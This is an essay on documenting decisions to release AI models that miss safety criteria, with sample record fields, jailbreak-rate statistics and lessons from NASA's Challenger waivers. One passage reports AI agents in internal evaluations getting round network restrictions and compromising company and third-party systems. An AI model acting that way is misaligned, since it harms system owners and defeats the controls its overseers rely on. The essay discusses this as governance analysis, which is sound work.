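# Recording decisions to release AI systems that miss their safety criteria

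## What separates an accepted risk from an oversight

AI companies set conditions, based on law or their own policy, that a system should meet before release. A typical condition limits how often a model may help with dangerous requests. Sometimes a company releases a system that has missed one of these conditions. Someone may have known and decided to go ahead, or nobody may have noticed. A decision record, a dated entry stating what an organisation decided and why, can help anyone who later investigates the release tell which happened.

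Many of the conditions come from frontier safety frameworks, which are policies developers publish to explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such a framework. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) links the frameworks to the commitments AI companies made around the 2024 Seoul summit, and notes that new laws, including California's SB-53, increasingly require companies to have frameworks.

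The EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to reduce risk until what remains is acceptable. It places separate duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. Under the deal summarised in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components.

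Suppose a developer's policy permits launch only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning questions it ought to refuse, such as ones about nerve agents. In the last test before launch, the model answers 7 in 100. The company launches it three days later. The following year, an investigator opens the release file and finds the policy, the test report and the launch announcement, but nothing that connects them. The threshold is realistic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's criterion as an answer rate "of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries".

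That file has at least five possible explanations. Perhaps the head of safety read the report, judged that the company's screening of new accounts compensated for the missed criterion, and approved the launch in a phone call. Perhaps a product manager read it, thought 7 was close enough to 5, and told nobody. The launch dashboard may still have shown the previous model's result, 4 in 100, so nobody opened the new report. Or a team lead who had heard that the numbers looked bad asked colleagues not to open the report until after launch. Or the policy team concluded, the day before launch, that the criterion covered only English queries, on which the model had scored 4 in 100.

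Delay can make an incident harder to investigate. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that providers of the most capable models can use to meet their duties under the AI Act, warns that information about what led up to a serious incident is often held in several places, and that some of it may be gone by the time the company learns of the incident. Outsiders have even less information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), external checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standard audit exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that far less is known about how developers decide to use new models internally, which they often do before any public release.

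### The terms

A *release criterion* is a condition that a law, standard or company policy sets for releasing or using an AI system. Release criteria are a narrow case of risk criteria, which ISO's *Risk management — Vocabulary* (2021) defines as the terms of reference for judging how much a risk matters.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once safety measures are in place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a system is safe, gives an example. Training a model on human feedback can make it less likely to produce harmful content but can also make it more sycophantic, and whoever is responsible for the risk may choose to accept the sycophancy.

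*Risk acceptance* is a decision to proceed by someone who knows about a remaining risk. ISO's older wording, which SNIA's *risk acceptance* entry reproduces, is an "informed decision to take a particular risk". Nobody can make an informed decision about a test result they haven't read. If they read it, put it aside for later and forget it, they had the information but made no decision. ISO's phrase does not mention writing, so the head of safety's phone call counts. OpenSSF's *Risk Acceptance* entry, from a glossary for open-source software security, is stricter and requires a "clearly documented decision". That is a good rule for a company but a poor definition for an investigator, who often needs to establish whether someone accepted a risk without documenting it.

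An *exception*, or waiver, is permission to depart from a named requirement, usually for a stated scope and time. The *accepting authority* is the person or body entitled to accept a given risk for an organisation. In US federal computer security, this is what NIST calls an *authorizing official*, who has authority to "formally assume responsibility" for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. In a company, it might be the chief executive, a safety committee or the board, and it may differ from one risk to the next.

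An *oversight* is a failure to notice or consider something, but law and policy in this field mostly use "oversight" to mean supervision. Article 14 of the AI Act is headed "Human Oversight", and the Code of Practice lists "systemic risk oversight" among the responsibilities that a company should assign. A sentence like "the release was a matter of board oversight" could therefore mean either that the board supervised the release or that it overlooked it. "Supervision" is the safer word for the legal and policy sense.

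### Three facts and five cases

An accepted risk differs from an oversight mainly in three ways: whether anyone knew that the model had missed the criterion, whether someone with the authority to decide chose to go ahead, and whether both happened before release.

Establishing that someone knew about a missed criterion is harder than it looks, because they must have known both the result and the rule. A tester who sees 7 in 100 but has never read the policy knows only the result. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a real episode with a similar gap. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of another firm, Hugging Face. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance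 until an audit in July, so for weeks they lacked the understanding needed for an informed decision.

A release can begin as an oversight and become an accepted risk later. If the head of safety first learns of the 7 in 100 figure a week after launch and leaves the model running, that decision accepts the risk of continued use from that date. The launch itself remains an oversight. Filing the decision under the launch date would hide this by making it look as though the risk had been accepted before release.

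| Case | Did anyone know of the miss before release? | Did someone entitled to decide choose to go ahead? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised acceptance | Yes | Yes, before release | The head of safety reads the result and approves launch by phone |
| Acceptance without authority | Yes | No | A product manager reads the result and lets the launch proceed |
| Oversight | No | No, or only after release | The dashboard shows an old result and nobody opens the new one |
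| Deliberate avoidance | Someone suspected it and chose not to look | No | A team lead keeps the report unopened until after launch |
| Criterion changed or reinterpreted | Depends on which wording applies | Perhaps, but about the wording | The policy team limits the criterion to English the day before launch |

Deliberate avoidance differs from an oversight because someone with reason to suspect a bad result decides not to find out. If a team lead avoids seeing a test result this way, an investigator who asks only what people knew can't distinguish the avoidance from an oversight. Evidence of the decision will rarely be in the test report. It is more likely to be a cancelled meeting or a message asking for results to wait.

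Changing a criterion may be proper, since criteria can be badly drafted and tests go out of date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026 and another numbered after those. A new version number does not mean that any criterion became looser, but nobody can say whether a model met a criterion without first establishing which version applied on the day. In the invented release, it matters whether the policy team had seen the 7 in 100 figure when it settled on English. If it had, it accepted the risk but called the decision something else, and permission to interpret a policy does not obviously include permission to do that.

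Some histories straddle the rows. A tester might notice the miss and email a manager who never reads the message. One employee knew, nobody decided, and for the organisation as a whole the release looks most like an oversight, though one in its communication rather than its testing. Had the tester noticed and deliberately kept quiet, it would look more like an acceptance without authority. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a similar warning about its own classification of human failure: some cases do not fit a single category, and several causes may combine. So the table works best when an investigator applies it to one person at a time, and only then asks what the organisation did. (When the law treats an employee's knowledge as the company's own is a separate matter.)

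### Two things called acceptance

People also use "acceptance" for two different decisions: to take on the risk left after a system has met its criteria, and to release a system even though it has failed one.

Safety standards mostly address systems that meet their criteria. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which a developer compares the assessed risk with criteria fixed beforehand, adds safety measures and reassesses if the risk is too high, and releases the system once the risk is acceptable. The British defence ministry's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* requires, at minimum, agreement that the project has met its tolerability criteria and made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. NIST's *Acceptable Risk* entry likewise covers only residual risk within limits the organisation has already defined.

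Security practitioners use the word more loosely. The OpenSSF entry refers to accepting an "unmitigated" risk as necessary or unavoidable. It also includes a definition from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, that allows an organisation to accept a risk because it falls within accepted thresholds or because fixing it would cost more than the likely loss. A form with a single box marked "risk accepted" cannot show which of these reasons applied.

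The two decisions need different records. After a pass, the record has to show that the system met each criterion and why the remaining risk is tolerable. After a miss, it has to identify the failed criterion, show that someone entitled to grant an exception did so, and include other details such as the exception's scope and expiry. If the head of safety in the invented case had signed a page reading "residual risk accepted", most readers would have taken it to mean that the model passed.

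Some frameworks make it hard to tell an accepted risk from an oversight. The one that sets the limit of 1 in 20 also has a clause stating that the expected benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A model can therefore fail to meet the limit without clearly breaching the policy. The assessment that quotes this clause criticizes the framework for having no clear protocol for weighing benefits against risks.

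The Code of Practice takes the opposite approach. Its signatories commit to proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they are to hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. As written, this rules out knowingly releasing a model whose risks remain unacceptable. But signatories write and justify their own acceptance criteria, and may update them. A company determined to launch would therefore have some incentive to revisit the criterion instead of admitting that the model missed it. This is one reason the last row of the table deserves as much attention as the first.

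### Why the difference matters

The obvious reason to distinguish the two is to assign blame. HSE separates errors, which are unintended, from violations, which are deliberate but usually well-meant departures from a rule. An oversight is an error, and the product manager's silence is probably a violation. The head of safety's approval may be neither, if the policy allows exceptions and lets that person grant them, though it may still have been a bad decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a review should judge the decision rather than its outcome, so that the record can defend a reasonable choice that turned out badly, but not someone who ignored a warning without writing down a reason. This seems right, but it presupposes that the reviewers know there was a choice. If the file doesn't record one, a company can describe the release as an accident and leave out the person who approved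 it.

The opposite mistake, assuming that someone is to blame for every missed criterion, is also common. Psych Safety's *Strategies for Learning from Failure* summarises work by Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organisations' failures were truly blameworthy. They estimated 2 to 5 per cent, but said that 70 to 90 per cent are treated as if they were. These figures are impressions rather than counts, and they come from organisations in general, but they suggest that an investigator who always assumes a culprit will often be wrong.

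The two cases also need different remedies. If the dashboard was out of date, the company needs better detection, such as a launch system that pulls the current result and blocks release when it is missing. HSE similarly says that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses but better design can make them rarer. Replacing the head of safety after a dashboard failure would not fix the problem, because the successor would rely on the same dashboard. If the head of safety saw the figure and approved the launch on poor grounds, a better dashboard would not help, because the figure had already been seen. The company then needs to improve judgement or incentives, perhaps with a second approver or an accepting authority whose bonus does not depend on the launch date.

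Some psychological evidence supports this distinction. *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* cites research that ties violations more closely to attitudes and other social factors, and errors more closely to how well people process information. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* concludes that the two need different countermeasures. Both papers are about individuals working with machines, not launch committees, so they support the general idea but not any particular remedy.

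A wrong label may do the most damage to what a company learns from the release. SNIA's entry adds that accepted risks are subject to monitoring and review, which is possible only for a risk that somebody knows about. A company that approves the launch because account screening would make up the difference is also predicting that few dangerous users will get through, and it can check that prediction against six months of misuse reports. If the reports are bad, it has learned that it was relying too heavily on screening. In the dashboard history, nobody made that prediction. The same reports might still show that screening is weak, but not that anyone had misjudged it, and the company would have to look elsewhere to find out why nobody opened the test report.

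## What a decision record must contain

In the hypothetical release, the head of safety could have answered most of the investigator's questions with a page of notes written on the day of the phone call. Software teams have kept similar notes since at least 2011, mainly to help future colleagues.

### Records that software teams keep

An architecture decision record is a short file explaining one choice about a program's design. Michael Nygard, a programmer, coined the term in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Nygard was concerned about newcomers who find an odd decision and don't know the reason for it. They may mistakenly keep the decision after circumstances have changed, or reverse it when it served a purpose nobody has noticed.

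Nygard's format has a title and four parts. The context describes the facts and pressures behind the choice in neutral language. The decision states what the team will do, in full sentences. The status is "proposed" until the people involved agree and "accepted" afterwards. The consequences section covers the effects of the decision, including unwelcome ones. Each record is a page or two long, and the team numbers its records in order and never reuses a number.

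A team that changes its mind keeps the old record, marks it "superseded" and points to the new one. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, sets a stricter rule that nobody should reopen or change a record once the team has accepted it. That rule matters even more for an AI release, because staff who could edit a March entry in June, after an incident, might replace their original reasoning with hindsight. Numbering the records also helps, because a deleted entry leaves a gap. The 2026 article also suggests recording the serious alternatives, how confident the team was, and what should make it reconsider.

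Software decision records are less useful for showing who was entitled to decide, since a team is usually recording its own choice, which it can later revisit. Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency* that the format has no place for the authority or rule that settled the matter, the limits of the decision, or a way to challenge it. If the record doesn't name the authority, a reader can't tell the head of safety's approval from the product manager's. Information security has more experience with that problem.

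### How security officials accept a risk

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) describes how US federal agencies should decide whether a computer system may operate. An assessor tests the system's controls (its required safeguards) and reports any deficiencies. The system's owner can fix some of them or attach an addendum disputing a finding, but the assessor's original results stay unchanged. The authorising official then reads the whole package and approves or refuses. The official may not delegate the decision to accept the risk. An approval comes with conditions and, unless the agency monitors the system continuously, a termination date. A new authorising official reviews the existing decision and, if the risk still seems acceptable, signs for it again.

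Deficiencies that the agency means to fix go into a *plan of action and milestones*, which lists the tasks, the resources they need and the dates for finishing them. NIST does not require an entry for a deficiency that the official has accepted. This saves paperwork, but when a deficiency appears in the assessment report and not in the plan, the reader cannot tell from those documents whether the official accepted it or the plan's author forgot it. The reader has to check the authorisation decision, which may not record the answer.

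FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, addresses this with a deadline. Under its *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), which becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026 with a grace period until March, a provider must label as "accepted" any vulnerability that it will not fully deal with within 192 days of evaluating it, and explain why. The label records only the provider's decision, and the customer may need to make its own. GitLab's *FedRAMP Vulnerability Deviation Request Procedure* tells staff at the software company that the business cannot accept such a risk itself, because that decision belongs to the government agency's authorising official.

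The *New Zealand Information Security Manual* (GCSB, 2025) requires the owner of a government system who asks for an exception to document the reasons, the effect on other agencies' systems, the alternative safeguards and their strength, the remaining risk, and a review date. An exception covers a requirement that the agency can't meet at all, and it can last as long as the system's accreditation. A waiver is short-term and covers a requirement that the agency can't meet yet. The system can't get full accreditation until the agency has met the waiver's conditions. An AI developer could use a similar waiver, releasing a model to a few customers and withholding full approval until it passes a retest.

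Exceptions tend to stay in force after the circumstances that justified them have changed, so registers usually include an expiry date. Under the *IT/Information Security Exception Request Process* at Cal Poly, a Californian university, an exception lasts one year unless it specifies otherwise, and renewal is not automatic. UT Austin also requires the owner to update an exception when the exposed systems, their ownership or the risk materially changes.

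### The fields of a release record

Brandes proposes deciding which fields a record needs by removing each one on its own and asking what a reader can no longer do. The reader of an AI release record mainly needs to tell apart the five cases described earlier.

General AI guidance covers some of this. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) repeats NIST's advice to mark which remaining risks a developer has accepted, transferred or only minimally reduced. It also recommends documenting the trade-offs and decision process behind a model release, but for risks within the organisation's tolerance, so this advice mainly applies to models that have met their safety criteria. Ziosi and colleagues write more broadly that justifying a deployment means documenting and validating the reasoning for going ahead.

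Suppose a company's policy allows at most 5 successful jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, in 1,000 attempts. The test finds 9. The company launches a week later, and the log contains this entry:

> 10 March. Jailbreak results slightly above target. Risk accepted, mitigations in place. Approved by Safety.

This entry at least shows that someone knew the result missed a target. But a reader can't tell which target was missed, by how much, what the mitigations were, or whether "Safety" was a person with the authority to approve the launch. The middle column of the table gives a better entry for the same launch, and the right-hand column gives the question that would go unanswered if the company left that field out.

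| Field | Entry | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion as it stood | Release policy 3.2, section 4: at most 5 successful jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts. The limit applies to the measured rate. | Did the company miss the criterion, or had it changed the wording or the reading? |
| Measured result | 9 in 1,000 (0.9%; 95% interval 0.47% to 1.70%). Release candidate 4, tested 3 March. | Was this the model that launched, or an earlier one? |
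| Knowledge of the gap | The model fails this criterion. The chief safety officer read the full test report on 4 March. | Did the person who signed know about the miss? |
| Options considered | Delay two weeks and retrain; launch to everyone; launch to 500 business customers (chosen). | Did anyone weigh a delay, or did they treat the launch date as fixed? |
| Reasons | All nine jailbreaks used one role-play trick, which a new filter blocks. A delay would also breach a customer contract. | Did the company think the risk small, the test faulty or the fix too expensive? |
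| Dissent | The head of testing objected that the filter had faced too few prompts. | Did everyone agree, or did nobody ask? |
| Compensating measures | Filter live since 8 March. It blocked the nine original prompts and 46 of 50 new variants. | Was the safeguard working at launch, or only planned? |
| Accepting authority | Chief safety officer, under section 7, which allows exceptions of up to 60 days. | Was this an authorised acceptance or an acceptance without authority? |
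| Date | Decided and written 9 March. Launch 10 March. | Did the decision come before the release or after it? |
| Expiry | 8 May. Covers the 500 customers only. | Is the company still accepting the risk, or has it forgotten about it? |
| Conditions that reopen the decision | A jailbreak that gets past the filter in use; a wider launch; a new model, filter or chief safety officer. | Did the decision cover what happened later? |

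The knowledge field is the most useful part of the record for distinguishing an acceptance from an oversight. A signature shows only that someone signed, but people could assume it also shows what the signer knew and leave the field out. The sentence "the model fails this criterion" makes the signer acknowledge both the result and the rule, and the date the signer read the test report helps reveal deliberate avoidance. If the testers sent the report on 3 March and the chief safety officer opened it on 11 March, the day after launch, an investigator would want to know why.

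The reasons should include the awkward ones. If an entry mentioned the filter but left out the contract, the decision would look purely technical, and a reviewer would have no cause to ask whether the company would have launched without the filter. If nobody dissented, the recorder should write "none" under dissent, but only after someone has asked. The row for compensating measures covers both what an alternative safeguard is and how strong it is, an approach borrowed from the New Zealand manual. Here the safeguard stopped 46 of 50 variants, and the four new ones that got through give the head of testing's objection some force.

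The date field needs two dates, one for when the decision was made and one for when the record was written. Brandes warns that readers have no way to distinguish an honest account written after the event from one that justifies the decision in hindsight. US courts similarly let government agencies elaborate later on the reasons they gave for a decision, but do not let them supply new ones. A company could apply the same rule to its own log and put each addition in a separate dated entry.

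A record can have all eleven fields and still lack the information they are meant to hold. Brandes damaged three invented records in 164 ways and ran them through an automatic format check. The check caught every record with a required field deleted but none of the others, and it passed a record whose claim, rule and limits were all blank. Brandes also looked at 25 real explanations that online platforms had filed under an EU law requiring them to give reasons for restricting content. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule. That sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. Someone has to read the entries, and even a careful reader may miss a false one, since detecting it takes evidence from outside the record.

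A decision can be bad even if its entry is complete, and the head of testing may have been right about the filter. The entry lets a reviewer disagree with the chief safety officer's actual reasoning instead of guessing at it.

### A limit on the rate or on the interval

The first row of the table includes the sentence "The limit applies to the measured rate". This detail can determine whether the model failed.

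A test of 1,000 attempts gives only an estimate of how often jailbreaks succeed. A model whose true rate was exactly 0.5%, right at the limit, would still produce nine or more successes about 7 per cent of the time. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. One common version for proportions is the Wilson interval:

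(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate (0.009), n is the number of attempts (1,000) and z is 1.96. The result is 1.088% plus or minus 0.614 percentage points, or about 0.47% to 1.70%, so the 0.5% limit is just inside the range.

"At most 5 in 1,000" could therefore mean three things. If the limit applies to the measured rate, the model passes with up to 5 successful jailbreaks and clearly fails with 9. If the model fails only when the whole interval lies above the limit, it passes with up to 9, because with 10 the interval starts at 0.54%. If the model passes only when the whole interval lies below the limit, no successful jailbreaks are allowed, because even 1 gives an interval that reaches 0.56%.

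Testing laboratories routinely face this problem. ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, uses the term *decision rule* in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) for how a laboratory accounts for uncertainty when it declares a pass or fail. ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before measuring anything, and the report must identify the rule and the specifications met or missed. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, adds that simple acceptance criteria alone cannot define a valid decision rule. ILAC also permits verdicts between pass and fail, such as "conditional fail" for a result that is over the limit by less than a set margin. With a margin of 0.6 points, about the uncertainty in this test, a result of 0.9% would be a conditional fail.

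A company that has not fixed its rule in advance can choose one after seeing the 9 successes, and will be tempted to choose the lenient reading. The log would then show no missed criterion and no exception, although somebody had in effect accepted the risk by choosing how to read the limit. The lenient reading also makes small tests easier to pass. One success in 100 attempts is a higher rate than 9 in 1,000, yet it would pass because the interval is so wide. With 90 successes in 10,000 attempts, the interval would be roughly 0.73% to 1.10%, which would settle whether the rate exceeded the limit. The company could have run a larger test, and a fuller entry would explain why it didn't.

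Even the right interval covers only sampling error. It assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful when all nine successes used the same trick, and it can't account for attackers who try something the testers didn't. For a release record, the measured rate is probably the better basis for the criterion, with the interval reported alongside it, because staff can apply the rate without arguing about statistics on launch day. It matters more that the company chooses between the two before the test.

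### Refusals and nil returns

So far the log contains only acceptances, so a missing entry for a launch could mean that the model met every criterion, that nobody checked, or that someone asked for an exception and was turned down.

In security practice, a refusal counts as a formal decision. Denial is one of the possible outcomes of NIST's authorisation step. Cal Poly's chief information officer has to explain a denial in writing, and the office keeps every request, approved or denied. At GitLab, a denied request stays on the plan of action and staff must develop a plan to fix the problem.

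An AI developer needs a "considered and not accepted" entry for similar reasons. Suppose the chief safety officer had refused the exception on 9 March and the model had launched on 10 March anyway. The launch might pass for an oversight if the log omitted the refusal, but an investigator who saw the refusal would know to ask who had overridden it. A refusal also explains later tests. If the company retrains the model and a second run finds 4 jailbreaks, a reader who didn't know about the refusal might suspect that the company had repeated the test until it got a number it liked. Nygard's "proposed" status is also useful, because a model that launches while its exception is still proposed has launched without authority.

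When a launch meets all its safety criteria, the log needs an entry saying so, known as a *nil return*. FedRAMP has a similar requirement. Providers must report at least monthly and summarise all their activity on vulnerabilities since the previous report, so readers know that something is wrong if a month's report is missing. If providers reported only problems, readers couldn't tell whether a month without a report meant that there were no problems or that the provider had failed to report them.

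A useful nil return lists each criterion with its result, the model version and the test date. In the dashboard case from the previous section, a return that said only "no criteria unmet" would not have helped much. The launch team saw the old model's 4 in 100, so they would have filed the return in good faith and it would have been false. A full list would have shown that the new model was launched on the old model's test, and an investigator could have identified the oversight in minutes. Someone might even have noticed it before launch.

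A criterion with no result should count as unmet. Otherwise, a team lead could keep a missed criterion off the record by leaving the report unopened. Under this rule, the lead would have to open the report, ask for an exception or enter a false result.

### What logging costs and where to set the threshold

Teams often start decision logs and then stop. *Context Matters* (2026) cites a study by Buchgeher and colleagues of more than 900 GitHub projects with architecture decision records. About half had fewer than five records, which suggests that many teams gave up after a trial. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) gives the range as one to five and adds that adoption is low but rising. Some of those projects may have had few decisions worth recording, so the figure doesn't prove that teams gave up, but it is a reason to avoid any scheme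 that depends on engineers being eager to keep records.

Short entries help, and the article on Fowler's website recommends a single page with links to any supporting material. Grouping unmet criteria also helps. The New Zealand manual lets a system's owner combine several unmet controls in one request. For AI releases, grouping makes sense only when the same reasons and safeguards apply to each criterion. For example, a filter that blocks jailbreaks does not address a failed privacy test.

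Every missed release criterion should get a log entry, though a small miss can have a short one. Nygard's threshold for recording a decision is that it be "architecturally significant", but logging only significant misses would leave the person who sees a miss to decide whether it counts. The product manager who thought 7 was close enough to 5 would have logged nothing. A release criterion is already a threshold, which the company chose when it had no particular launch to defend. NIST similarly lets a system's owner judge a finding inconsequential but keeps the finding in the assessment report.

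Decisions that involve no missed criterion can have a much higher threshold for being recorded. A company might log changes to a criterion or its test, the removal of a safeguard, and any launch that a member of the safety staff objects to in writing. If its policy has 24 criteria and a model misses one, the release needs one full entry for the missed criterion and a table covering the other 23. Software can fill in most of the table from the test results.

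If the log still grows too long, the criteria may be at fault. Under Cal Poly's procedure, a constant stream of similar exceptions is a sign that the standard itself may need to change. The developer should then revise the criterion openly, with a dated entry and reasons, before the next test. Once Cal Poly has granted one type of exception, it also grants later requests of that type unless there are special circumstances. That rule may be reasonable for an old printer, but it suits AI releases less well. The next model may be able to do more harm when a jailbreak succeeds, so the same jailbreak success rate of 9 in 1,000 may carry more risk.

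## How spaceflight, defence and medical devices handle unmet safety requirements

Spacecraft, weapons and medical devices can kill people when they fall short of a safety requirement, whereas accepting a weakness in a computer system rarely puts lives at risk, because information security mostly protects data. The organisations that build and buy these products have had to decide who may approve one despite an unmet requirement, and what that person must put in writing.

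### NASA's waivers and formal dissents

At NASA, a waiver releases a project from a requirement that is already in force. Under the agency's current rules for spaceflight programmes, the project explains which requirement it can't meet, why, and what risk remains, and the office responsible for the requirement decides whether to grant the waiver. Engineering, safety and medical specialists from outside the project's chain of command must agree to any safety risk in their field. If the risk is to people, the programme manager must formally accept it, and those who will bear it, or their representative, must consent. AI companies would struggle to copy the consent rule, since most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no connection with the company.

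A NASA employee who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a *formal dissent*. Where time allows, the two sides write a joint document listing the facts they agree on, their differences and what each recommends. The document goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above, and the dispute can go as far as the NASA Administrator. A manager is not supposed to settle the dispute by keeping it from superiors, which is roughly what happened before the Challenger launch in 1986.

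### The waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and NASA had counted on the second to hold if the first failed.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the space shuttle Challenger accident, found that the shuttle programme had required parts such as the booster joints to be fail-safe since 1977, meaning that the shuttle could still end its mission safely after one failure. By 1982, managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, had concluded from tests that the joint flexed under pressure and that its second sealing ring might then not seal. They reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. In March 1983, about a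 week before the next launch, NASA waived the fail-safe requirement. Two officials told investigators that the agency approved the waiver so that the launch could go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection to the launch.

This was formally an authorised acceptance, but several managers, including one who had approved the waiver at the level below Weeks, still believed that the second ring would work unless the parts fit badly. Neither the waiver nor the list of critical parts mentioned this belief. A reader would have concluded that NASA had agreed to fly with one reliable seal, although some of the people who agreed thought there were nearly always two. Engineers at Marshall disputed the calculations behind that belief, and they could have challenged it more easily if the waiver had given it as a reason.

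The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it began to burn them, engineers worked out how much damage the rings could tolerate. In 1984 they predicted at most 0.090 inches of erosion and noted that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed in the laboratory, a margin of about 5 per cent. The tracking system listed the damage as no obstacle to future launches. On a flight in April 1985, the first ring never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, and the second ring was also damaged. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, placed a *launch constraint* on later flights, which meant that the problem needed attention before each launch, but he then waived it for six flights in a row.

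NASA's rules required launch constraints to be reported to the shuttle programme's managers, but they apparently never heard of this one. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any of the briefings for the reviews that cleared flights for launch. Other warnings lost detail as they moved up the organisation. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis, which included a warning that cold made leaks more likely, became a one-page chart for headquarters. The chart left out temperature and described the risk as acceptable partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had formally recorded two years earlier that the joint had no redundancy.

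The constraint then dropped out of Marshall's tracking system. In December 1985 the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem, although engineers were still looking for a fix. One of them testified that he had proposed this "because I was asked to do it". Staff marked the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy later called the entry a mistake. He said the constraint had still applied and he had waived it for Challenger too, but there was no record of a waiver for that flight. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in "several inches of paper" from Challenger's readiness reviews. An investigator with only those papers would have concluded that the launch met its requirements.

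In a teleconference on the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and a Thiokol vice-president faxed a signed recommendation to launch. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said that NASA would have waited for 53°F if they had known.

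The managers also missed a pattern in their own data that evening because they compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 at 63°F or below. This is another reason for a decision log to include launches that met their criteria as well as those that didn't.

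NASA as a whole both accepted a risk and overlooked it, because Mulloy knowingly accepted it and several of the officials who ran the launch had not been told about it.

### How repeated acceptance made a defect seem normal

The Rogers Commission thought that NASA had accepted growing risks because earlier flights had survived them. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared this to Russian roulette. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, came to a different explanation using an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. She had chosen Challenger as a case of organisational misconduct, but when she examined the three most controversial alleged rule violations, she found that NASA's rules had allowed all of them. Commission members had taken "waive" to mean "ignore", but a NASA waiver was a signed document that followed an extra review.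 The words "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared on charts for parts throughout the shuttle because NASA's procedure required engineers to judge whether each remaining risk was acceptable.

Vaughan found that on flight after flight, engineers discovered damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first acceptance set a numerical standard. After a safe flight, that standard became a precedent and the starting point for the next acceptance. Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had prepared many of the charts used to justify earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes the conclusion of Vaughan's 1996 book that mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced".

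Vaughan is persuasive about the managers' sincerity but seems too generous about the rules. She describes a launch constraint as a way to get an extra review. A 1980 Marshall letter quoted by the Rogers Commission was stricter, keeping the constraint in place until engineers had fixed the problem or had reason to conclude that it would not happen on the next flight. Mulloy based his waivers on the weaker claim that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. The constraint should also have been reported to the programme's managers, whatever Mulloy believed.

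The disagreement affects what a record should be designed to prevent. If managers were gambling, it might help to make them sign their names and answer for the result. If they sincerely thought the shuttle was safe, they would have signed anyway. A better safeguard would then be to compare each new exception with the original requirement, which here was no erosion at all, and to list every exception granted since. Each of Mulloy's waivers might look reasonable beside the one before, but the whole series would have been harder to approve when compared with that requirement.

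Better records did not prevent a second disaster. Vaughan's *System Effects* recounts that NASA began to log all anomalies and track trends after the Challenger disaster in 1986. But its new safety office did not get the direct authority over safety work that the Rogers Commission had called for, and the safety offices at NASA's centres still got their money from the projects they checked. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing at launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as normal too.

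### Starliner: one risk accepted and one overlooked

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule temporarily lacked full control before controllers recovered four of them. The capsule returned to Earth without the astronauts, who came back on another spacecraft in March 2025. In February 2026, NASA published an investigation and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

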